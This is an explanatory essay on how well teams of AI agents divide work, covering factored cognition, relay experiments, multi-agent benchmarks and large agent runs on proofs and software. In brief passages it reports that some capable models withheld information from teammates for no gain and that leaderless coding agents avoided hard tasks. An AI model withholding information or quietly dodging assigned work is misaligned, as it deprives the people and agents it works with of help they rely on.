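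In other ways, the human record may understate how well AI instances could divide work. Polymath projects stalled partly because people lost interest, and both Maynard and his fellow participant Pace Nielsen worried that hiring or tenure committees would give them little credit. Instances don't have these career concerns. Participants also found it hard to keep up with the blog, whereas an instance can read a 163-page paper in minutes. Some of the losses in large software teams presumably come from training, waning motivation and slow conversation, but we can't tell from the studies how much.

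Other limits came from the problems themselves. Nobody could derive a bound until someone had found a value of k. The hardest question about magmas required combining several constructions, no matter how many easier questions other people had answered. A team of copies would face the same dependencies, though faster instances might get through them sooner.

Copies would also lack some of what made the human groups useful. During the prime-gap project, Thomas Engelsma shared a collection of patterns he had computed more than a decade earlier, and four specialists contributed a better way to handle one type of estimate, based on work they had done separately. Copies of a single model would all start with the same knowledge. Sornette and colleagues gave two reasons why large groups did so well, one of which was that a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional member. Copies would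 all be equally able, so adding more of them would not raise that chance.

It is also hard to predict from these results how a million copies would perform, because the largest teams that Gote and colleagues studied had about 1,700 members. A million is more than nine doublings beyond that, so even a small error in the estimated loss per doubling would grow large. A million copies would produce about 60 times as much as 1,700 with the 22% loss, but only about 22 times as much with the 30% loss.

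## Can hard reasoning be cut into pieces that no single worker sees whole?

In each of the collaborations that worked best, a few people, such as Tao or the project's maintainers, kept track of the whole. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way of working in which nobody has to. One worker receives a hard question, splits it into smaller ones and passes those to other workers, who may split them again. Each worker combines the answers they get back and passes the result to whoever asked them. The research group Ought set out to test this approach, which it called *factored cognition*. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) describes dividing difficult thinking among "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

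Christiano's motive was safety. Developers can collect many examples of what a trustworthy person does in a day, but few of what that person does in a year. They might therefore train an AI to imitate short stretches of work, then combine many of them into a more capable system. If this works for hard questions in general, it would also let a developer put a very large number of instances to useful work.

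### One question in pieces

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans give a simple example of the problems Ought used in one experiment: how many ways are there to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers? The method is easier to see with 5. The first worker sorts the sums by their largest number and passes on four questions:

| Largest number | Question for another worker | Answer |
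|---|---|---|
| 4 | How many ways are there to make 1 from numbers up to 4? | 1 |
| 3 | How many ways are there to make 2 from numbers up to 3? | 2 |
| 2 | How many ways are there to make 3 from numbers up to 2? | 2 |
| 1 | How many ways are there to make 4 using only 1s? | 1 |

Adding the answers gives six. The workers don't need to know that the original question was about 5, but they need the limit on the size of the numbers. If the first worker had sorted the sums by their first number and left out the limit, 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 would have counted as different sums, and the total would have been 15 even though every worker answered correctly.

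For 100, the full tree has about 190 million branches, one for each way of writing 100 as a sum. But fewer than 5,000 of the questions in it are different, so a shared list of answers would save almost all the work. Some questions still have to wait for the answers to others, and with this way of splitting, the longest chain is about fifty questions.

### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took part in Ought's relay experiment. Each worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. One of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

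The volunteers spent a combined 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and solved four. Fifteen of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, so some may have gone unsolved only for lack of time. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay work by inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone, though they had not compared the two rigorously and thought players might improve with practice.

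The 41 players in the longest chain made substantial progress, but a single wrong line of code survived to the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the mistake. In other chains, the notes became so messy that later players had to spend their turns tidying them. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and, a few times, spending the whole ten minutes reading what others had tried. The same person made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no knowledge of the larger problem.

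Relay players work one after another, so the experiment tested whether people can pass on half-finished reasoning, not whether adding people saves time. In 2019 Ought moved on to trees of sub-questions, with software that showed each person only one. In an experiment it reported in January 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time, without seeing the review or the other steps. They caught some false claims but disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

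### Could workers who last a day invent something new?

Practice and better notes might fix most of what went wrong in the relay. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a more basic objection in March 2018, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined copies of a smart agent that knows arithmetic, each able to run for one day in total, long enough to learn algebra. He asked how any number of them could invent *Hessian-free optimization*, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which measure how a slope changes, without writing out the full table of them. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries.

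An agent that doesn't know calculus might grasp second derivatives through a metaphor such as acceleration. Yudkowsky saw no metaphor that would explain the new method well enough for an engineer to use it, and he thought someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with one.

He accepted that the agents could carry out the necessary computation. Any computer program can be reduced to steps that a clerk with a pencil could follow, so enough clerks could run an AI program by hand. But then the agents would be like a dog trained to operate a computer, and the intelligence would be in a program that somebody else had to write. He also worried about safety, because well-meaning agents can't prevent the misuse of something they don't understand.

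Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and that they should test this on simple tasks where they expected different results. A commenter who supported his proposal responded to the calculus example. The commenter argued that anything people can express formally can be spread over many workers, and that intuition merely reaches the same conclusions faster. Each worker might track a different condition that a theory has to meet. Brute-force search could replace insight, provided the workers could reliably judge the results.

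That reply is more convincing for using calculus than for inventing it. Someone using calculus can take its formal terms from a textbook, but the first person to think of a new method has to find the terms. A million instances could try brute-force search instead, but the number of candidate ideas may be far too large even for them.

Another commenter thought the length of each worker's shift was decisive. The commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists with a week each, working one after another, could match a single scientist working for a year. But ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one scientist's week, because each newcomer needs time to learn what the others have found. If that takes two days, a scientist with a five-day shift has three days left for new work, and a scientist with a one-day shift has none, however many colleagues there are.

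AI instances avoid part of this problem because later ones can start as copies of one that has already learned calculus. A developer who only wants results also doesn't need the one-day limit in Christiano's safety scheme. But what the first instance has learned must still fit in its context or be added to the model through further training.

Christiano's view would gain support if a group of short-lived workers divided up a problem themselves and solved it, and the solution required an idea none of them started with. Repeated failures by well-practised groups on problems that one person can solve in a week would support Yudkowsky's view, if the groups succeeded only when someone gave them a procedure to follow. The relay experiment tested neither possibility. In the 2018 discussion, a commenter thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like Yudkowsky's, and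 expected good demonstrations within one to two years if so. Two years later, the same commenter reported reasonable progress on easier problems, but said it was much slower than hoped.

### A million steps without a mistake

When the procedure is known, very small pieces can work very well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

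The researchers made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, for each move. Each call contained the current position, the previous move and a rule: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next call.

Without checks, an error rate of one in a thousand would give less than one chance in 10^455 of finishing correctly. The system therefore sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first one to get k votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were more likely to be wrong. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

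1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. The table shows the smallest lead that makes this chance at least 95%.

| Errors per answer | Lead needed (k) | Chance of a perfect run | Answers needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.9% | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 4 | 98.9% | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 8 | 97.6% | 10.5 million |

Meyerson and colleagues set k at 3, and the system solved the puzzle without a single mistake. One move needed 18 votes.

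Extra instances could hardly speed up the job, even though it was split into a million pieces. Instances can cast the three or so votes on each move at the same time, but they can't start the next move until they have the new position. If a call took five seconds, the puzzle would take about 61 days with either three instances or a million. A single instance casting all the votes in turn would need about six months.

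A different division removes most of this wait. To move 20 disks, a player moves the top 19 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the 19 back on top of it. The positions at the start and end of each stage are known in advance, so one instance can plan the first stage while another plans the last. Each can then split its own stage in the same way. After about twenty rounds of splitting, or less than two minutes at five seconds a round, a million instances would have written out every move. (Anyone moving real disks would still have to make the moves in order.)

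### Steps that nobody can list in advance

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the one-move-per-call method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the method failed on the version with thirteen pieces in each block, which takes only 195 moves.

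The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. If it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes gives the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only 2% of the time. On such moves, adding copies of the same model therefore makes the result worse. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so adding votes from other models might help.

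Pushkin and Abbé instead made each piece of work larger. When the votes on a move disagreed, their system had the model generate sequences of eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then counted the choice each sequence implied for the disputed move. Planning further ahead could reveal that a move led to a contradiction. With this method, o4-mini's success rate on puzzles with twelve pieces per block rose from 16% to 56%, and it solved 76% of those with thirteen.

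Both teams gave the model the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a given strategy from insight, which they mostly leave to future work. In a preliminary experiment, some instances proposed ways of splitting a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The instances chose how to split the problems, but people have known ways to split a multiplication for centuries.

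For less familiar tasks, designers often have to choose when to plan. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI agent teams, separates methods that write a complete plan before acting from methods that extend the plan as results arrive. Writing a complete plan has worked significantly better than reacting step by step on some complex web tasks. Complete plans also suit large teams, since everyone can see at the start which pieces don't depend on each other. Extending the plan is safer when the next step depends on the result of the last one, but each extension adds a round of waiting.

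Splitting an uncertain task very finely can also leave a worker with the wrong instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that elaborate splitting can give a step guidance that doesn't fit what the step turns out to need, and that the right amount of splitting depends on how uncertain the task is. In the ministry's battery project, for example, an instance might be told to secure a ten-year supply of the substitute material. If the pilot plant then shows that the material degrades, the instance can stop negotiating if it knows the purpose of the contract, but it may go ahead and sign if it sees only its own piece.

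## When do AI agents do better as a team than alone in controlled tests?

A team of agents does better than a lone agent only if the gains from working in parallel outweigh the mistakes its members make because each sees only part of the job. For a fair comparison, researchers need to give the lone agent and the team the same model, tools and amount of computation.

### One agent against four kinds of team

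Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent* agents work without exchanging messages, and the system simply joins their outputs together.
- In a *centralized* team, one agent hands out the work and reviews what comes back.
- In a *decentralized* team, the agents debate as equals over several rounds.
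- A *hybrid* team has a central agent but also lets the others exchange some messages directly.

The tests used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each trial had a budget of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning. Team members had to share this budget, so each got fewer rounds of work than a lone agent. The table shows average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks.

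| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

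Kim and colleagues report these differences as relative changes, which makes some of them sound larger. The 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise of 28 percentage points, and the 9.2% gain on web research is a rise of three. On Minecraft planning, every kind of team had a success rate 39% to 70% lower than the single agent's. On the sixth set of tasks, which used the command line, independent agents did about 2% better than the single agent and centralized teams did 19% worse.

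Records of the runs suggest why finance and planning came out differently. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did useful work. In the finance tasks, one agent could study regulation and news, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, all without waiting for each other. A single agent studied these topics in turn and covered them less thoroughly.

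The fixed budget made the planning losses worse, because keeping track of the game used most of each agent's tokens and messages took some of the rest. The teams would probably have lost less if every member had had a full budget, though the first two agents would still have had nothing useful to do. The study also measured success rather than speed, and speed may be the main concern of a developer who has a million idle instances and plenty of tokens.

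The main results barely changed between versions of the paper. The first version covered four sets of tasks and reported a gain of 80.9% on finance. A later version added software and command-line tasks, where teams gained little or nothing. In that version, the formula Kim and colleagues fitted to predict success explained 37% of the variation in new cases, down from 51%. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

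The new title refers to a finding that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold is less certain than the title suggests. Decentralized teams gained slightly on office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The formula's term for whether a strong single agent reduces the value of extra agents also lost statistical significance under stricter checks. The contrast between finance and planning is better evidence. It fits a later theoretical paper, *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the gains from larger teams follow the classical laws of distributed computing and that the task's structure limits them.

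### When no agent has all the facts

A team has a harder job when each member starts with only part of the information. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents and asked every agent to report the answer for the full data. Its 30 tasks fall into three levels. At the first, such as finding the largest number in a list, each agent can work on its own share and send one result to a collector. At the second, such as keeping a running total, agents mainly need results from their neighbours. At the third, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need information from any other.

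They measured the damage by comparing a team with one agent that received all the data:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Level | Data for 2 agents: alone → team | Cost | Data for 50 agents: alone → team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 97% → 82% | 15% | 33% → 18% | 46% |
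| Neighbours | 90% → 62% | 31% | 30% → 6% | 80% |
| Everyone | 80% → 41% | 49% | 27% → 0% | 100% |

The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the 50-agent jobs were 25 times the size of the 2-agent jobs. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when more agents join a job of fixed size. Even the single agent failed most of the 50-agent jobs, so a coordination cost of 100% means the success rate fell from 27% with one agent to zero with the team. The test is also stricter than most real work, where one correct copy of a sorted list would usually be enough.

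In 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, agents answered before they had enough information. One did so after contacting 28 of the 100 other agents. This kind of failure looks easy to prevent with a program that refuses to accept answers until every share of the data has arrived. In 30% of the runs the agents couldn't agree, and in 29% an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly, which has little to do with teamwork. Some runs failed in more than one way.

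The agents also had no assigned leader, an arrangement that current models handle badly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another like software tools, with defined requests and replies, but have trouble dealing with one another as long-lived equals.

### Unequal budgets

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that the many earlier papers that found teams did better rarely controlled for the number of model calls, the total cost or the number of retries. A team that makes thirty calls may beat an agent that makes one because the team had more attempts.

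One study compared six systems that automatically design teams of AI agents with a simple vote, in which the same model answered each question five times and the most common answer was chosen. The vote usually did as well or better, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The automatically designed teams did significantly better only on very difficult mathematics, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the six systems produced 14 final designs, seven of which just asked the model the same question three times and combined the answers.

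Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, found much the same with GPT-4.1. Five of six team designs scored between 2.6 and 11.3 percentage points below a single agent under matched conditions.

Jwalapuram and colleagues classify the vote as a single-agent method, but a developer could run its five attempts on five instances at once. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate coordination than against using several instances.

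They also wrote a puzzle that suited a team. The task is to work out which investor could reach a profit target first, using a month of share prices and a list of investors' trades. The automatic teams rarely beat the vote. The researchers then designed a team by hand, with separate agents to find and calculate each investor's figures and an ordinary program to assign the work and compare the results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.0% with the vote to 96.5%, at a similar cost. Some of that gain probably came from the program, which doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. GPT-4o did not improve, because it kept making errors within the pieces.

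So dividing the work well helped far more than adding agents, but people had to supply the division, and they had the advantage of having written the puzzle, which nobody has with a new diplomatic crisis.

### A rule for when to split

If a poor split is worse than none, a team needs some way to decide before it starts. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, propose a rule for any group of tasks that could run side by side. One agent doing them in turn needs the sum of their lengths. A team needs only the length of the longest task, plus the effort of relearning what the lead agent already knew and the effort of making the results consistent. Splitting pays if

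sum of all tasks > longest task + relearning + making consistent

SquidAgent removes most of the relearning by starting each worker as a copy of the lead agent's session. The lead agent also writes down shared conventions, such as names and formats, before the workers begin. Because SquidAgent's estimates are rough, it splits the work only if the left side is at least 1.9 times the right.

The ministry's surveys of suppliers, substitutes and treaties take 30, 20 and 16 hours, for a total of 66. If agreeing on conventions takes four hours, the team needs 34 hours and the ratio is 1.94, which is high enough to split the work under the rule. If it takes six hours, the ratio falls to 1.83, which is too low, so one agent does everything even though the team is expected to finish 30 hours sooner. The margin protects against bad estimates but rules out some real gains.

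SquidAgent measures task length in tokens rather than hours because models predict their own speed poorly. Across 59 tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time.

On nine writing and programming projects, SquidAgent was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the same model, and the quality was about equal. On four of the projects, output was 28% slower when sessions weren't copied, which suggests that copying an informed instance saves time. One project was a mathematics reference book with six chapters and four appendices full of cross-references. The chapters went faster in parallel, and the appendices went faster one after another. Lin and colleagues chose the 1.9 margin partly because it gave the right answer for this book, so the book is weak evidence that the rule will work elsewhere.

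To find the best team size, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents, though total use kept rising as the team grew. They call eight the most efficient size, but low use per agent could also mean that each agent had less to do. The measure leaves out quality and speed, so it can't show that eight agents do better than four or thirty-two.

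The researchers then built a version of Brooks's surgical team, with a coordinator and specialists. It completed 85.7% of the required functions across five applications, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, but took an average of 215 seconds to Claude Code's 160. Most of the extra time came from one application.

### Why copies add less than their number suggests

The 63% chance that a thousand one-in-a-thousand tries will find a proof depends on the tries being independent. Copies of one model share training and therefore many of their mistakes. Suppose the model has a 10% chance per try on one problem in a hundred and no chance on the other ninety-nine. The average chance per try is still one in a thousand, but a thousand copies, or even a million, would solve only 1% of the problems.

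The same thing happens when copies make estimates, such as the size of a rival's stockpile. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n estimates is only as reliable as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.2, a hundred copies are worth 4.8 independent estimates and a million are worth 5.

In one of the automatic systems that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined, agents playing different roles all agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and in more than 90% with GPT-5. The later agents therefore rarely added a different answer, though this doesn't prove that the agents shared errors, since agents who are all correct also agree. Giving the agents expert roles didn't help either, as a team of plain "assistants" scored 54.4% and the team of experts scored 53.4%.

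Different models got stuck on different moves in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle, so mixing models might help a team, but the gains on web research were small at best. Kim and colleagues found that mixing raised the scores of decentralized teams by only two percentage points, mostly because of the stronger model in the mix. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the strong model.

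Even when one copy finds the right answer, somebody has to recognise it. Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. From a million answers it accepts 1,000 right and 9,990 wrong, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. Generating more answers doesn't change this chance. A checker that accepted only one wrong answer in 100,000 would raise it to 99%.

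Lean is that kind of checker for mathematical proofs, and a set of tests can come close for some software, but nothing similar exists for a plan to end a blockade. Using another instance as the judge brings back the problem of shared mistakes and may add new ones. When GPT-4o had to choose among nine candidate answers in another of the automatic systems, it picked the first more than 45% of the time. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards answers early in the list. The independent teams in Kim's study had no judge, which helps explain why they did worst on all five sets of tasks in the first table.

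### Newer models and larger jobs

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort, on building applications. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

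The most encouraging results for teams come from problems where agents can see whether they are making progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many tasks as about four times as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with team size. Success rates were still low, at around 8% or less. A team of four also shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human entry.

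In that experiment, one agent's discovery could help all the others, and a smaller file was clearly better than a larger one. Park and colleagues also report that teams reliably solved a task that no single agent could, so teamwork improved ability as well as speed. They warn that agents working separately may do better than teams when computing power is limited or progress is hard to measure.

Training agents to work together might change these results, since companies have mostly selected models for what they can do alone. Among large general-purpose models, *Compositional RL* (2026) found no significant link between how well a model scored on its own and how much it contributed to a team. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested models in a game where they lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.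 Some capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. Explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that were simply bad at the task. Such failures look easier to fix than the difficulty of dividing a task whose steps must be done in order.

We can also learn little from these studies about jobs too big for one agent's context. Their largest teams had 100 members, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of agents in some recent runs. Ten million customs records won't fit into any single context, so the ministry couldn't give them all to one instance at once, as Liu and colleagues did with their data. Without a team, it would need one instance to read the records in batches and keep notes. That instance might lose important details between batches, as the players in Ought's relay did,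 and it would take far longer. For a job of that size, even a team with high coordination overhead could be the better choice.

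## What have teams of hundreds or thousands of AI agents achieved?

Companies have given their largest agent teams real projects, usually without having a smaller team do the same work. Anthropic came closest to such a comparison in 2026, when two of its agent teams, of very different sizes, wrote out the same enormous proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Formalizing it in Lean requires writing out every step, including the earlier mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community project to do this since 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

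In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had finished the job in eleven days in August. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a much larger team then repeated the job in just over a day.

| | First run (August) | Second run (published in November) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
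| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Model | comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Given at the start | the theorem's statement and public Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions and 47 proved lemmas |

In several early attempts at the first run, the agents had some success but then lost track of the state of the project, and the attempts failed. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they lost sight of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University had designed for this kind of job.

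Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of mathematical statements. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can split it into smaller ones and write a proof that assumes them. Other agents search the graph for statements that still need a proof. Each statement is in a separate file from its proof, so the computer can check a proof using only the statements it relies on, and many agents can work without editing the same file.

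This removes most of the waiting. The ministry's draft had to wait for the surveys' findings, but in a formal proof, an agent can use a result as soon as it has the exact statement, while another agent proves it. The agents could therefore finish the later steps of the argument before the results they relied on had been proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that at 10 pm on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved, including two of the deepest parts of the argument and the theorem itself.

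Agents still had to split statements in order, because a statement can't be split before it has been written. A false statement could waste all the work built on it, so agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the ninth day, one agent found a false statement at 10:10 am, and the team corrected it and finished that branch before 1 pm. Two days later, a false lemma passed one review, but another agent caught it by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

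Keeping the files separate led to duplication. According to the model's own later count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The agents were also poor at predicting how long work would take. They estimated that one step would take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

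### What the thousand agents added

The second team did not use Prove2Me. Its prompt made one agent the lead, responsible for splitting the problem and assigning the pieces to 999 helpers. Over 28.7 hours, the lead had an average of 1.7 minutes per helper, so most of the coordination presumably went through a shared database, where the agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Each agent wrote its proofs in a separate copy of the project and submitted them to the main version, where a program checked them.

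Each agent also had its own virtual machine. Earlier, when the researchers put 100 agents on one machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

The second team took about a ninth of the time, partly because it wrote only a third as many tokens. It also wrote about three times as fast, producing about 70 million tokens an hour across its thousand agents, compared with 23 million in the first run. But it had at least ten times as many agents, and many of them may have spent much of the run waiting for tasks or for Lean to check their files.

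Even that factor of three may be partly due to the newer model, which may have run at a different speed or needed fewer attempts. It also had a better start, because 59 of the 60 statements in its instructions were milestones on the way to the theorem. Finding such milestones is much of the work of dividing a proof, and the first team had to find them as it went, with only occasional remarks from people, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The 47 lemmas came from the first team's finished proof. A run by fifty agents with the same model and starting material would have made a fairer comparison.

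### Joining the parts of a large program

A Lean proof that passes the computer's check will fit with the rest of the project, but software seldom comes with such a guarantee. Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents had written a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. They wrote 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

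At first the work divided easily. The compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, and each agent claimed a different one by writing a file in a shared folder. Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Because this was one giant job, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having sixteen of them didn't help.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already worked. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had handled those files correctly. If it didn't, the test could move some of them back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Like the clicks on Simon's defective safe, this let the agents learn about each part separately, so they could fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some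 pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to search for those pairs as well.

A team building something truly new would have no GCC to compare its work with. Even with GCC, the agents struggled to keep the parts working together. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to block changes that broke existing features. He then tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but wasn't fully successful, because fixes kept breaking other things. He judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do, so later models might do better.

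Larger software teams have had trouble dividing the work. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at the company Cursor in which hundreds of agents worked on a single project and wrote more than a million lines of code. One of the projects was a web browser. At first, agents had to lock shared files before changing them. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of the work, reports that twenty agents then completed only as much as two or three would, because they waited for locks or forgot to release them. After Cursor removed the locks, agents with nobody in charge avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits. Cursor eventually divided them into planners, workers and judges (Fortune, 2026).

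### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

The compiler agents were building a program whose intended behavior was already known, and the Fermat agents were following a proof from the 1990s. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat agents' success. Discovery is harder to divide among agents because nobody knows at the start which intermediate results will be needed.

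The largest published attempt concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the speed can grow without limit, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This resolved a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million prize.

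OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents worked in separate groups and could send messages only within their own group. On 1 September, researchers set groups to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two saying that the flow stays smooth and two saying that it can break down, and proving any one is enough. The researchers suggested different versions to different groups so that the agents could explore both possibilities without first knowing which was right.

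Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, which asked the same question about the Euler equations. These equations leave out the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction. The researchers took agents off the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and put them on Navier–Stokes. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such guidance and had around 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI's account doesn't give the total number of agents across all the groups that tried the problem.

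The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler group started with the others, more than half of that time had passed before other agents could build on its result. Even ten thousand agents couldn't have started building on it any sooner. The researchers also switched to a further trained version of the model partway through, so the total time partly reflects that improvement.

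While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, most pairs never communicated directly. The team avoided much of the coordination work that grows with the number of pairs because its members worked mostly on their own and the researchers moved the best ideas between groups.

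It still cost "millions of dollars", according to OpenAI executives cited in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People also disagree about what the agents started from. Scientific American reports that their method resembled one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using, but OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work.

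Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours with an older model, GPT-6 Astra. Some of that wait may be avoidable, because Anthropic says many of its recent results were formalized while Claude was still working out the proofs.

### One agent and one prompt

A month later, OpenAI released 372 more results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Almost all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them.

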